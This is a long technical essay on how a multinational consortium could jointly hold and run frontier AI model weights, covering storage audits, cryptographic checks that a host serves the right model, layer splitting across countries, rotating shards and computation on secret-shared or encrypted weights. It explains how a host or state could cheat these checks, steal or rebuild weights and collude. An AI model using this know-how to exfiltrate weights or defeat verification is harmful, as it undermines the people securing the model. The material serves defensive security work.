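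An audit shows only that a member can obtain the data, not that it stores the data itself. If all nine founders are supposed to keep a full encrypted copy, eight could delete theirs and fetch each requested block from the ninth. Every audit would succeed until the ninth copy was destroyed. Short deadlines make this harder, as does giving each founder a differently encrypted copy, although a founder could still rent storage from a neighbour. An audit also doesn't predict how a government will behave, since a founder can prove every month that it holds its share and then refuse to use it.

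### Is the host serving the model in custody?

After an unlocking, the other founders may use the model only by sending questions to the host's data centre and receiving text back. The host could give them a model that is cheaper to run or deliberately weakened and keep the real one for itself, and they might not be able to tell from the text alone.

One check is to run the same question through a trusted copy of the model and compare the answers, but these can differ even when both copies are correct. Chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. That order changes with the type of chip and with how many other requests the machine is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model with 235 billion parameters answered the same question 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely next word, and produced 80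 different answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that thousands of requests to OpenAI's service with fixed random seeds also gave differing answers, but that they diverged at only a small number of positions.

Karvonen and colleagues use this sparseness. A language model computes a score for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software then adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest result. If the host and the checker start from the same random seed, they add the same noise. The checker runs the host's whole answer through a trusted copy of the model and, at each position, records how far the host's token scores below the top token, up to a limit. The gap is zero if the two tokens match. A tiny gap suggests rounding, and a large one suggests a different model. The checker averages the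 gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest machines.

With the same seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which have about 8 and 30 billion parameters, the method could distinguish a model whose weights had been rounded to four bits from the original after 300 tokens, with a score above 0.999 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation. If the host also sends compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, two tokens are enough. But those fingerprints show only that the model could have processed the text, because a host could write any text, run the model over it and send valid fingerprints.

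Subtler changes were harder to detect. On the larger model, the checker could not reliably detect a small increase in randomness when honest hosts might be using either of two kinds of chip, because honest results then varied more. A consortium with data centres in several countries would probably also have mixed hardware.

The bigger difficulty for a consortium is that the checker needs the weights. If the founders put a trusted copy in Canada to check the American data centre, Canada also has a readable copy. Removing the rounding differences would not change this. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that gives identical results every time, so checkers can test whether two answers are equal, but somebody still needs the weights to run the model a second time.

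Cryptographic proofs avoid the second copy. The host proves that the committed weights produced the answer, and the checker needs only the commitment and the proof. These proofs have become much faster. For a 400-billion-parameter model, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

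| System | Model | Proof size | Time to check | Work for the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, as reported by Help Net Security | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 17 seconds on 24 threads | 72 to 94 times ordinary use |
| Sable, by Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds on one core | 41 to 50 times its own unproven calculation |

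Proving every answer would take too much computing, but the founders could check a random sample. The host would first publish a fingerprint of each answer, and the other founders would then choose which ones it has to prove. If they pick one in a thousand, FlashProve's overhead falls to between 7 and 9% of the host's ordinary computing. A host that had substituted 1% of the answers would have about a 1% chance of passing 459 checks.

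These systems prove the output of a slightly different model from the one people normally use. FlashProve and Sable both replace ordinary arithmetic with whole numbers, and the host has to serve that version. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 answers from ordinary arithmetic matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. The change also reduces quality somewhat. In Solberg's tests on Qwen2.5-32B, the whole-number model's most likely token was the same as the original's at 86% of positions. FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens of context, far less than real work requires, and a proof covers only the tokens that the checker selects. Anthropic also warns that the time it takes to make a proof could leak information about the weights.

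*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to prove answers from ordinary, unmodified serving software while keeping the weights hidden, and reports no false rejections in millions of calibration checks on five models. If this holds up, it would remove a large obstacle. However, the claim comes from a single independent researcher, and the test on a running 30-billion-parameter model used public weights.

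Other work saves time by checking only part of each calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the host commits to all the intermediate results, then reveals a few that the checker selects. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds on Llama-2-7B, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof using an older system, zkLLM. But the host must also reveal the weights used in the selected steps, so each check exposes a small part of the model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) instead generates proofs for a sample of the model's layers. It has been tested on a model with 70 billion parameters, but only in a single run.

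The consortium must also get the commitment from a source it can trust. Ticong points out that a customer who accepts it from the company being checked has no independent evidence of which model it identifies. Unlike most customers, the founders can avoid this problem by requiring the host's proofs to use a commitment that the founders made together when they put the model into custody. A chip can also sign a statement about the software it is running, which takes far less computation than a proof but requires trust in the chip's maker.

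### Why no check can rule out another copy

Even if every check succeeds, the host may still have a second copy of the readable weights in another building. This is possible even when the shares are consistent, the key opens the file, the root matches, all nine founders pass their audits, and the host proves every answer.

A commitment can't show whether the host has a second copy of the data, because both copies have the same root and match the commitment equally well. No protocol can reveal a second copy if the members learn about the host's computers only through the messages those computers send. A host with two copies can answer every challenge from the first and leave the second switched off, so that its messages are identical to those of a host with one copy.

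The same argument explains why no member can prove that it erased its old key share after a refresh.

The members can prove that a particular device no longer holds the weights by sending it enough random data to fill its entire memory, then asking for all of it back. If the device returns everything and has no hidden storage or outside help, it has no room left for the weights. This test doesn't rule out copies that the operator made on other devices beforehand.

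## Running a model whose layers are held by different members

Model splitting is meant to keep the complete weights from the host without encrypting them. As in the example of Alice and Bob, each member keeps some of the layers on its own computers, and every request passes from country to country until all the layers have processed it.

### How a split model runs

A language model writes one token at a time. Suppose it has 90 layers and each of the nine founders holds ten, with the United States at the start of the chain, Canada next and Japan at the end. Each new token takes one trip along the chain:

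1. The United States turns the latest token into a long list of numbers, runs the list through its ten layers and sends the result to Canada. These intermediate results are called activations.
2. Canada runs the activations through its own layers and sends the new result to the next member.
3. Japan finishes the calculation, picks the next token and sends it back to the United States, where the next trip begins.

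Each member stores its own intermediate results for the earlier tokens, so only the activations for the newest one have to travel.

If any founder switches off its machines, the model stops immediately. Every founder therefore has a veto over every use, which is the strict form of shared governance that Martic and colleagues wanted. But a founder in the middle of the chain sees only lists of numbers and can't check which question they came from. If Canada wants to allow medical research and refuse military planning, it has to trust the United States to report the questions truthfully. The arrangement also reduces privacy, because the United States can read every question and Japan can read every answer.

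A plain chain needs all nine founders to run the model. To let any six of them run it, the consortium would have to store each layer in several countries. It could cut the model into 126 pieces and distribute them like the keys in Shamir's puzzle, so that any six founders have all the pieces between them. But any five would lack only one piece, so they could read more than 99% of the model.

### Half a second per token

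If each hop between countries takes 60 milliseconds, a trip through nine countries and back to the start takes 9 × 60 = 540 milliseconds, not counting computation. One user would get a little under two tokens per second. An answer of 500 tokens would take four and a half minutes, and 20,000 tokens of reasoning before the answer would take three hours.

Faster lines would hardly help, because almost all of the 60 milliseconds comes from distance and the equipment along the way. The activations for one token contain as many numbers as the model is wide. At a width of 16,384 and two bytes per number, that is about 32 KB per hop, which a ten-gigabit line can send in 0.026 milliseconds. A loop through the nine capitals is roughly 40,000 kilometres long even if the cables run straight, and light in glass fibre takes about 0.2 seconds to cover that, so no network could deliver more than about five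 trips per second.

The consortium can serve many users at once, though. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, write the time for one hop as

delay + (number of requests × data per request) / bandwidth

With 1,000 requests in a batch, each hop carries 33 megabytes and takes 60 + 26 = 86 milliseconds. The full trip takes 0.78 seconds and produces 1,000 tokens, one for each user. The system produces almost 700 times as many tokens per second as before, but each user waits slightly longer for each token. Several batches can also circulate at the same time, so that Canada works on one while Japan works on another.

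A small, fast model can shorten the wait by guessing the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in a single trip. According to *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference* (2025), with N members, a delay of t per link and k tokens accepted per trip, this saves about (N-1)t(k-1)/k per token. For nine members, 60 milliseconds and four tokens, that takes 360 milliseconds per token off the original 540. Guessing also multiplies the data on each hop, because every candidate token has its own activations. When Chen and colleagues limited their links to 500 megabits per second or less, their software turned guessing off because it brought no net benefit, but governments could afford faster lines.

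Training is limited more by the volume of data than by delay, because the model processes whole texts in one pass instead of making a separate pass for each token. A training run on ten trillion tokens would send about 330 petabytes over each link in each direction. A ten-gigabit line would take more than eight years to carry that, and a line a hundred times as fast would take a month.

### Results from real networks

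Petals is a system for running large models on volunteers' computers, each of which holds some of the model's layers. In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) used it to run BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on 14 servers in Europe and North America. One user got 0.83 tokens per second. The same servers handled 179 tokens per second when processing large batches of existing text, which doesn't require a separate trip through the servers for each token.

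Borzunov and colleagues also tested BLOOM on simulated networks. The delays in this table are for a round trip between machines:

| Servers and users | Network | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|
| 3 servers, 1 user | 1 gigabit per second, under 5 ms | 1.71 |
| 3 servers, 1 user | 100 megabits per second, under 5 ms | 1.66 |
| 3 servers, 1 user | 100 megabits per second, 100 ms | 1.23 |
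| 10 servers, 10 users | 100 megabits per second, under 5 ms | 1.05 |
| 10 servers, 10 users | 100 megabits per second, 100 ms | 0.34 |
| 14 servers on two continents, 1 user | The internet | 0.83 |

Cutting the bandwidth to a tenth barely slowed the three servers, but a longer network delay slowed them noticeably. The delay slowed ten servers far more than three, so it would be a problem for a chain of nine countries. These servers were weak by today's standards, so a consortium would compute faster, but the distances between members would still cause delays.

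Chen and colleagues ran a model with 30 billion parameters on three machines in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Moving the activations between the sites took 57% of the total time, compared with 18% inside a single data centre. Their system, BloomBee, compresses the activations and splits each batch so that the machines can compute while data is in transit. On a simulated 20-megabit-per-second connection, the two measures together increased output by 76%. They designed BloomBee for work that can wait, such as processing large sets of documents. A split model could do such work for a consortium, but would be much less suitable for conversation or for an AI system that must take thousands of steps in sequence.

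Engineers who build such systems also try to reduce their dependence on individual machines, but a consortium would want to keep that dependence because it gives each member a veto. *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (2025) finds that each additional stage adds delay, and *Parallax* (2025) therefore looks for the chain with the fewest stages. BloomBee leaves out machines that slow the others down. If a server fails, Petals finds another with the same layers and continues. A consortium that adopted these features unchanged could lose its vetoes, because the software would treat a founder that refused consent as a failed server and route around it.

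### Rebuilding the missing layers

A founder that leaves with its layers can put random numbers in place of the missing ones and retrain the model. Martic and colleagues measured how much this would cost an attacker who has all the training data and everything except the missing layers. They define the hardness of completing a model as

cost of retraining to a given level / original cost of reaching that level

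using the fastest retraining method available. If training took 100 days to reach its best result and the attacker matches it in 40, the hardness is 0.4. At 1, the stolen layers are worthless, because the attacker could do equally well by starting from scratch.

They trained two networks that recognise objects in photographs, AlexNet and ResNet50, and three that play games, A3C, Rainbow and IMPALA. In each test they reset one layer or small block of layers to random values and retrained the network. They tried up to four methods, such as retraining everything or keeping the surviving layers fixed. The table gives the range over the different missing parts for the best of these methods. The last column is for an attacker who would accept 80% of the improvement from an untrained network to the original's best result.

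| Network | Full recovery | 80% recovery |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 39–44% | 8–22% |
| ResNet50 | 34–36% | 1–8% |
| A3C | 11–66% | 5–57% |
| Rainbow, without the original's recorded games | 70–71% | 59–66% |
| Rainbow, with them | 39–52% | 26–35% |

Full recovery often took about 40% as much training as the original, and partial recovery of the networks trained on photographs took much less. The number of missing parameters made little difference. AlexNet's first layer has about 35,000 parameters and one of its later layers has 16.8 million, but replacing either took about 40% of the original training.

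The game-playing networks were harder to restore because they learn from their own play, and a damaged network plays badly. Rainbow recovered much faster when it could learn from games that the intact network had played. The host of a consortium's model could have similar material if it had recorded the model's past work.

These figures are upper bounds, as Martic and colleagues stress, because an attacker may find a faster method. The AlexNet result also seems to depend heavily on the timetable they chose. For every layer they tested, recovering to the 90% level took 50% as much training as reaching it the first time. They first reduced the size of the adjustments to the weights after 60,000 batches of photographs in the original training and after 30,000, exactly half as many, in retraining. The network probably passed the 90% mark soon after each reduction, whichever layer was missing.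 An attacker who made the reduction earlier might have needed less retraining.

Martic and colleagues removed only a small part of each network, so their results are closer to a case in which nearly all the founders collude than to one in which a founder defects alone and lacks eight-ninths of the model. The results are also the best available guide to the 126-piece design, in which five founders have to replace just one piece, and they suggest that five founders could come close to the original's performance with little compute. Language models, like ResNet50, have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. Martic and colleagues think these connections spread what the network has learned over many layers, which would explain why ResNet50 recovered most of its performance so quickly.

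The founders should at least give each member whole layers rather than a slice of every layer. Martic and colleagues expect missing slices to be easy to replace, because a common training technique makes networks robust to losing parts of each layer. Slices would also make the model very slow to run, because members would have to exchange results within every layer. At 60 milliseconds per layer, a 90-layer model would take more than five seconds per token.

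### Shards that expire

If the weights never change, a thief could assemble the model from shards stolen at different times, such as Canada's layers in March and Japan's in June. *Unextractable Protocol Models*, published by Pluralis Research in May 2026, addresses a version of this threat in which an attacker repeatedly leaves a network of volunteers and rejoins under a new name, receiving a different shard each time.

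The defence is to keep changing neighbouring shards in ways that cancel out. In a toy model, the United States multiplies its input by 6 and Canada multiplies the result by 5, so an input of 2 gives 60. On Monday, the two countries pick the random number 2. The United States multiplies its weight by it and Canada divides by it, which gives 12 and 2.5. The model still turns 2 into 60. On Tuesday they do the same with 4, and on Wednesday with 5:

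| | US weight | Canadian weight | Output for an input of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 5 | 60 |
| Monday | 12 | 2.5 | 60 |
| Tuesday | 48 | 0.625 | 60 |
| Wednesday | 240 | 0.125 | 60 |

A thief who steals the American weight on Monday and the Canadian one on Wednesday gets 2 × 12 × 0.125 = 3. The thief needs the missing factor of 4 × 5 = 20 to repair the model.

In a real model, the weights at the boundary form two large tables of numbers, or matrices. Call the last American matrix V and the first Canadian one U. An input x becomes xVU. The members choose a random matrix T that has an inverse, T⁻¹, which undoes it. Multiplying by T and then by T⁻¹ changes nothing, so

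xVU = xV(TT⁻¹)U = x(VT)(T⁻¹U)

The United States replaces V with VT, Canada replaces U with T⁻¹U, and both then delete T. After three changes, the American matrix is VT₁T₂T₃ and the Canadian one is T₃⁻¹T₂⁻¹T₁⁻¹U. Someone who has the American matrix from after the first change and the Canadian one from after the third would still need T₂T₃ to combine them, a matrix of about 268 million numbers at a width of 16,384.

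Because of the skip connections, the changes at both ends of a shard affect some of the same weights. An attacker therefore can't combine shards from different periods by repairing one boundary at a time, and needs all the shards from about the same time. Anyone who takes part in a change knows the T used in it and could use it to adjust a shard from just before the change, so newcomers have to wait for two changes before they receive a shard.

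Pluralis tested the method on Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, language models with about half a billion and one billion parameters. After 10,000 changes, their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had risen by less than 0.01. When the weights had fewer digits, rounding errors built up until the models were useless, but keeping a more precise copy on disk solved this. At one change every 30 seconds, Pluralis reports 3% more delay, 0.1% more network traffic and 10% more memory. A change takes about 0.05 seconds, which is only 0.17% of 30 seconds, and Pluralis doesn't explain why the delay is 3%. Each test ran on a single machine, so the overhead on a real network is unknown.

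Most of the 0.05 seconds goes into generating T, and the time this takes grows with the cube of the width. For a model eight times as wide, it could take around 25 seconds on the same chip. But a consortium could use a new T to change the shards once a day instead of every 30 seconds. This would take almost no computing time and would still force a thief to break into all nine countries within about three days.

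The method also works during training, which matters because a project that trains the model whole and splits it afterwards has already created a complete copy. In tests on small GPT-2 models, training with the changes worked as well as training without them and took 1.6% longer. The method requires a suitable optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Pluralis used Muon, and explains that the widely used Adam keeps records that the members can't convert when T changes.

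An attacker with a full set of mismatched shards could try to repair them by retraining. Pluralis simulated this by giving the layers of Llama-3.2-1B transforms from different times. The resulting model began with a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as an untrained one. Retraining it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computing needed to reach that level from scratch, and reaching 17 took about 80%.

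The Pluralis test is more recent than the work by Martic and colleagues and concerns language models, but it answers a different question, because the attacker has every layer and only the connections between them are wrong. The result also may not apply to nine countries. Pluralis broke the connection between every pair of neighbouring layers, whereas a chain of nine founders has only eight boundaries, and the ten layers inside each shard still fit together. An attacker could keep the existing weights fixed and train only the eight missing matrices, which contain about 2.1 billion numbers, or 0.2% of a trillion-parameter model. Nobody seems to have published a test of this case, but it could take much less training than the 60% in the Pluralis test.

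### A member with half the machines

Pluralis assumes a large network in which most participants are honest, the software assigns shards at random, and an attacker controls a tiny fraction of the machines. Suppose the attacker has one machine in a thousand, the model has 20 shards, and ten machines hold each shard. The attacker has to obtain all 20 shards within three consecutive changes. By the paper's formula, the chance of doing so in any given three is less than one in 10³⁰.

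If a host had half the machines and the software assigned nine shards at random among all the machines, with one copy of each, the host would have a 1 - 0.5³ = 87.5% chance of getting any particular shard within three changes. Its chance of getting all nine would be 0.875⁹, or about 30%. After a dozen changes, which take six minutes at the pace Pluralis tested, it would almost certainly have held a matching set of all nine.

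A consortium would give the United States a fixed set of layers, rather than assigning shards at random, and keep the rest elsewhere. If layers are divided in proportion to computing power, the United States, which has half the computing power, holds half the model. If each of the nine founders holds a ninth of the layers, the founder with the least computing power limits the model's speed. Suppose the other eight founders have equal parts of the remaining computing power, 6.25% of the total each. The United States can then use only an eighth of its machines for the split model, so 44% of the project's computing power sits idle in US machines that the founders are paying for.

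The layers have to be in different places as well as under different owners. The founders might install nine separately owned sets of machines in one American data centre for speed. The hops would then take well under a millisecond instead of 60 milliseconds, but the host could seize all nine shards on the same day. Changing the shards regularly would not protect against this, because shards taken at the same time fit together.

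Permanent members can also defeat the changes more easily than volunteers who come and go. Canada's layers come after American ones and before, say, British ones. If the United States and the United Kingdom secretly keep every T they have used with Canada, they can update a stolen Canadian shard of any age to fit the current model. As with old key shares, nobody can check that they have deleted these records.

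They may not need the records. In the toy example, the United States sends Canada the number 24 on Monday for an input of 2, and 480 on Wednesday for the same input. Dividing the second number by the first gives 20, the missing factor. The same method works with matrices if the attacker sees enough different activations, which at that width means at least 16,384 tokens' worth. Pluralis considers this impractical in a large network, where the same text is unlikely to reach the same attacker twice, and suggests watching for participants who send unusual activations. But in a consortium, a founder can ask the model the same questions again. If the founders run a standard set of safety tests every month, they produce the necessary data without anyone cheating.

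A state can also afford retraining that would be too expensive for a volunteer. Pluralis considers its attackers very likely unable to carry out an attack that needs more than a tenth of the original training compute. If the original training took five months, a host with half of the project's computing power could do 40% as much training in four months, or 60% in six. It might also accept a slightly weaker model to finish sooner.

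Splitting the layers among members still takes away the host's quickest way to get the whole model. If the United States seizes the data centres on its territory while the other founders hold their layers at home, those founders can stop their machines at once, leaving the host with a fraction of the model. That could give them months to negotiate or train a successor, whereas they would have no time with ordinary decryption.

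But the allies would be missing the American layers, so they couldn't run the model either. They could keep an encrypted backup of the whole model and divide its key under one of the rules that let them unlock it without the United States. To run the model, though, they would have to decrypt at least the American layers, and whichever ally received those layers would hold two shards instead of one.

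The arrangement would also slow safety research, because nobody could examine the complete weights. Pluralis acknowledges that its method prevents people from inspecting or disabling a model. Researchers in one country could study their own ten layers closely, but to follow how the model reached a particular answer, they would need the other eight founders to record and share their activations. Each time the founders shared activations, they would also give the researchers more data for rebuilding the layers they lack.

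## Computing on weights that stay secret

A member that holds some of a model's layers can read them, and may be able to retrain the rest. Cryptography can let the members run the whole model without any of them being able to read any weights. In secure multiparty computation (MPC), every member holds a secret share of each weight and computes with its shares. In homomorphic encryption, one member computes with encrypted weights, and a quorum decrypts only the answer.

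### Calculating with shares

A layer of a neural network mostly multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Suppose the matrix has the rows (3, 8) and (1, 6), and the input is (2, 5). The layer multiplies each weight in a row by the matching input number and adds the products, which gives 3 × 2 + 8 × 5 = 46 for the first row and 1 × 2 + 6 × 5 = 32 for the second.

Now suppose the United States and Canada hold additive shares of these weights, which look random but add up to the true weights modulo 97. Both countries know the input:

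| | First row | Second row | Result for the input 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US shares | 50, 20 | 90, 11 | 6, 41 |
| Canadian shares | 50, 85 | 8, 92 | 40, 88 |
| Sum modulo 97 | 3, 8 | 1, 6 | 46, 32 |

Each country multiplies its own table by the input without contacting the other, and the results add up to the right answer.

The members can't reveal the answer before moving on to the next layer, because someone who chose the input 1, 0 would get 3 and 1, the first column of the weights. The results therefore have to stay in shares, and from the second layer on the members must multiply secret weights by secret activations. This is harder because the product includes terms that combine an American share with a Canadian one, which neither country can calculate alone.

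### Multiplying two secret numbers

Donald Beaver published a solution in 1991. A dealer prepares two random numbers, a and b, and their product c, and gives the members shares of all three. This helper data is called a Beaver triple. Suppose the weight is w = 8 and the activation is x = 5:

| | US share | Canadian share | Total modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 60 | 45 | 8 |
| x | 30 | 72 | 5 |
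| a | 90 | 27 | 20 |
| b | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| c = ab | 50 | 73 | 26 |

The members then do the following:

1. Each announces its share of w minus its share of a. The announcements, -30 and 18, add up to d = -12.
2. Each announces its share of x minus its share of b. The announcements, 26 and 65, add up to 91, which is the same as e = -6 modulo 97.
3. Each multiplies d by its share of b and e by its share of a, then adds both results to its share of c. The United States also adds de, which is 72.

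The United States gets 72 - 48 - 540 + 50 = -466, or 19 modulo 97. Canada gets -84 - 162 + 73 = -173, or 21. These two shares add up to 40, which is 8 × 5. The method works because wx = (d + a)(e + b) = de + db + ea + ab.

The announcements reveal nothing about w or x, because a and b are random. However, the members can't hide two different secrets with the same random number, because, as *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) points out, this would reveal the difference between the two secrets. The weights stay the same from one token to the next, so the members can mask each weight matrix once and exchange only the masked activations after that.

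A dealer who hears the announcements can add a to d to get the weight. The dealer could therefore read the entire model by colluding with a single member. The members can instead produce the triples jointly, but this takes more calculation and communication.

Additive shares require every member to take part. *SSNet* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses Shamir's shares instead, but multiplying these directly raises the threshold. For example, the product of two straight lines is a parabola, which takes three points to determine instead of two. With a threshold of k, direct multiplication needs at least 2k - 1 members. A threshold of six would need eleven, and the consortium has only nine. Beaver's method avoids the problem because the members multiply their shares only by announced numbers. If they also hold the triples in Shamir shares, any six founders can run the model, and any five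 still learn nothing about the weights from their shares.

### Why some functions are so expensive

Between the matrix multiplications, a language model uses three kinds of function that are difficult to calculate on shares:

- Softmax turns a list of scores into proportions by taking exponentials and dividing each by their sum.
- Normalisation rescales a list of numbers by dividing it by their typical size, which involves a square root.
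- Activation functions bend the output of a layer. A common one multiplies x by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The members have to approximate these functions with additions and multiplications. A good approximation often uses different formulas for different ranges, so the members must find out which range a secret number is in. Their shares don't show this. In the example above, 60 and 45 are shares of 8, which is smaller than either. The members have to compare the secret number with the limits of the ranges, which takes either many exchanges or large amounts of helper data.

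Zhao and Fang (2026), in *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference*, measured Llama2-7B inference using CrypTen, an MPC library. Producing one token after a 512-token prompt took 429 seconds. The three kinds of function accounted for 73% of the time and 79% of the data sent, and softmax alone took 200 seconds.

Their own system, SOAL, reduces the total to 194 seconds. A few extreme activations, which tend to occur at particular tokens such as full stops and line breaks, force the approximations to cover a very wide range. SOAL puts those tokens before the user's prompt so that the extremes occur there, where the software can calculate them in advance. With a narrower range, normalisation needs two rounds of approximation instead of eleven. The change hardly affects the quality of the model's predictions.

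### Calculating on encrypted weights

The public-key encryption that hides the weight key can also show how homomorphic encryption works. As in Feldman's example, let g be 2, with powers calculated modulo 23, and let the private key be 7. The public key is then 2⁷, which leaves 13. A computer encrypts 3 and 5 as follows:

- For 3, it draws the random number 2 and stores 2² = 4 and 3 × 13² = 507, which leaves 1.
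- For 5, it draws 3 and stores 2³ = 8 and 5 × 13³ = 10,985, which leaves 14.

The host multiplies the first numbers, 4 × 8 = 32, and keeps 9, the remainder after dividing by 23. It then multiplies the second numbers, 1 × 14 = 14. The pair (9, 14) is an encryption of 15, and the host produced it without decrypting anything.

Members 1 and 2 hold shares 10 and 2 of the private key, and decryption takes two shares. Each member raises 9 to the power of its share and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. Member 1 calculates 9¹⁰, which leaves 18, and member 2 calculates 9² = 81, which leaves 12. Interpolation combines these into 18²/12 = 27, which leaves 4. Dividing 14 by 4 modulo 23 gives 15, since 4 × 15 = 60, which leaves 14. The two members have decrypted the product, 15, without anyone seeing the 3 or the 5 or reconstructing the private key.

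This encryption allows only multiplication, but a neural network also needs addition. Fully homomorphic encryption supports both, using different mathematics. Cryptographers have also developed versions of it with divided keys, and *Privacy-preserving Decentralized Deep Learning with Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) applies this approach to neural networks.

*Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) distinguishes between encrypting a model's weights and encrypting the questions sent to it. In much of the research, a user encrypts a question and sends it to a server that can read the weights. A consortium needs the weights encrypted instead. It would encrypt them with a public key, let the host compute on them in encrypted form, and divide the private key among the founders.

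Encrypting the weights makes the calculation slower. In the first layer, the host can multiply encrypted weights by an unencrypted question, but every later layer multiplies encrypted weights by encrypted activations. According to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026), multiplying two encrypted numbers takes substantially more computation than the other operations.

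Long chains of multiplications are another problem. In CKKS, a widely used scheme for encrypted neural networks, each multiplication uses up one of a limited number of levels (*AEGIS*, 2026). When the levels run out, the host must refresh the encrypted number with a slow procedure called bootstrapping, which also adds a small error. Approximating softmax and the other functions takes many multiplications in a row, and a language model repeats these approximations in dozens of layers.

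Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, ran an eight-billion-parameter model on an encrypted input of 128 tokens in 366 seconds on one H100 graphics processor. At full speed, the same chip could do the unencrypted arithmetic in about two thousandths of a second, so the encrypted run took more than 100,000 times as long. The test still did not protect the weights, which the server held in readable form.

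In 2018, Martic and colleagues estimated the computing overhead of each multiplication at over 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption and over 24 times for MPC. These estimates predate today's language models and are now mainly of historical interest.

### Consent to each answer

After an ordinary unlocking, the host has the decrypted weights and no longer needs the other founders. With homomorphic encryption, the host has only encrypted weights. It can compute with them freely, but it can't read an answer until six founders help decrypt it. If four founders later refuse to help, the host keeps the answers that were already decrypted but can't read any new ones.

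With MPC, the calculation stops if too few founders take part. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025) notes that a participant who refuses to send data prevents the model from finishing, but the data stays private. In a consortium, this works as a veto, though a commercial service would consider it a fault.

The founders must check what they are decrypting, because the host could submit a block of encrypted weights and claim it was an answer, and the quorum would then decrypt part of the model for it. To prevent this, another founder could repeat the calculation on its own copy of the encrypted weights. This requires no secret, and the results should match exactly, but it doubles an already enormous amount of computation.

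Governments also can't vote on every token. A 500-token answer would need 500 decryptions if the host had to read each token before calculating the next. The founders would have to let their machines approve requests automatically, perhaps with a daily limit and a list of permitted purposes. If they run MPC on readable questions, each founder sees what the user is asking, unlike a founder that runs only the middle layers of the model.

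Six founders who collude can bypass all of this, because they have enough shares to recover the weights or the private key.

### Members who break the rules

Most of these systems assume that the participants are honest but curious: they follow the protocol and only try to learn more from the messages they receive. A host that has decided to defect would not follow the protocol. If Canada secretly added 1 to its announcement about the activation in the multiplication above, the members would end up with shares of 48 instead of 40, and the difference is the weight, 8. In a real model, the later layers would obscure the change, but it could still affect the final answer and reveal something about the weights.

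Maliciously secure protocols keep the secrets safe even if some participants cheat, and they are becoming more efficient. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) protects both the input and the weights in a three-party system, and was tested on BERT and GPT-2, two small language models from 2018 and 2019. It ran a standard block of a language model up to 5.3 times as fast as earlier systems with this protection. Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that *LightShark* runs 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast as the previous best two-party system.

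*SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) would be more relevant to a consortium of nine because it works with many parties. The amount of data sent grows in proportion to the number of parties rather than to its square, and Lv and colleagues report that long-distance connections slow it down relatively little. It ran up to 18.9 times as fast as earlier systems.

### How fast the largest tests run

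*From Models to Services* (2026) reports that PUMA was the first system to run a language model with seven billion parameters under MPC, and that it needed about five minutes per token. The model's owner gives secret shares of the weights to three servers, none of which can read the weights alone. This is close to what a consortium would want, except that any two of the servers could reconstruct the model.

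The table compares PUMA with larger or more recent tests. All of them assume honest-but-curious parties.

| System | Model | Parties | Network | Time for one pass | Data sent | Who can read the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | LLaMA-7B, 7 billion parameters | 3 servers | 20 gigabits per second, 0.15 ms | About 200 s, 8-token prompt | 1.8 GB | None of the servers |
| SOAL, by Zhao and Fang | Llama2-7B, 7 billion | User, provider and trusted dealer | 10 gigabytes per second | 194 s, 512-token prompt | 261 GB | The provider |
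| SOAL, by Zhao and Fang | Mixtral 8x7B, about 47 billion | User, provider and trusted dealer | 10 gigabytes per second | 668 s, 512-token prompt | 985 GB | The provider |
| Homomorphic encryption, by Fan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, 8 billion | User and one server | Not needed during the calculation | 366 s, 128-token prompt | Only the encrypted input, keys and result | The server |

Only PUMA keeps the weights from everyone who runs the model. SOAL hides them from the user, but its provider starts with a readable copy. The same kind of calculation works on weights that no party can read, so SOAL's running times are a useful guide to how long that would take.

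Some faster systems prepare large amounts of helper data in advance. When Zhao and Fang adapted SOAL to one of these, it processed 1,024 tokens with GPT-2 in 18 seconds. But the dealer first had to supply 165 GB of keys, and each run needs a new set.

### A frontier model in nine countries

SOAL sent about half a gigabyte per token with Llama2-7B. A model with 90 layers and a width of 16,384 has about eleven times as many activations. If traffic grows in proportion, two founders would exchange about 6 GB per token, which would take about five seconds on a 10 Gbit/s line. Nine founders would exchange more. When the founders split the model by layers instead, each hop carries only 32 KB per token.

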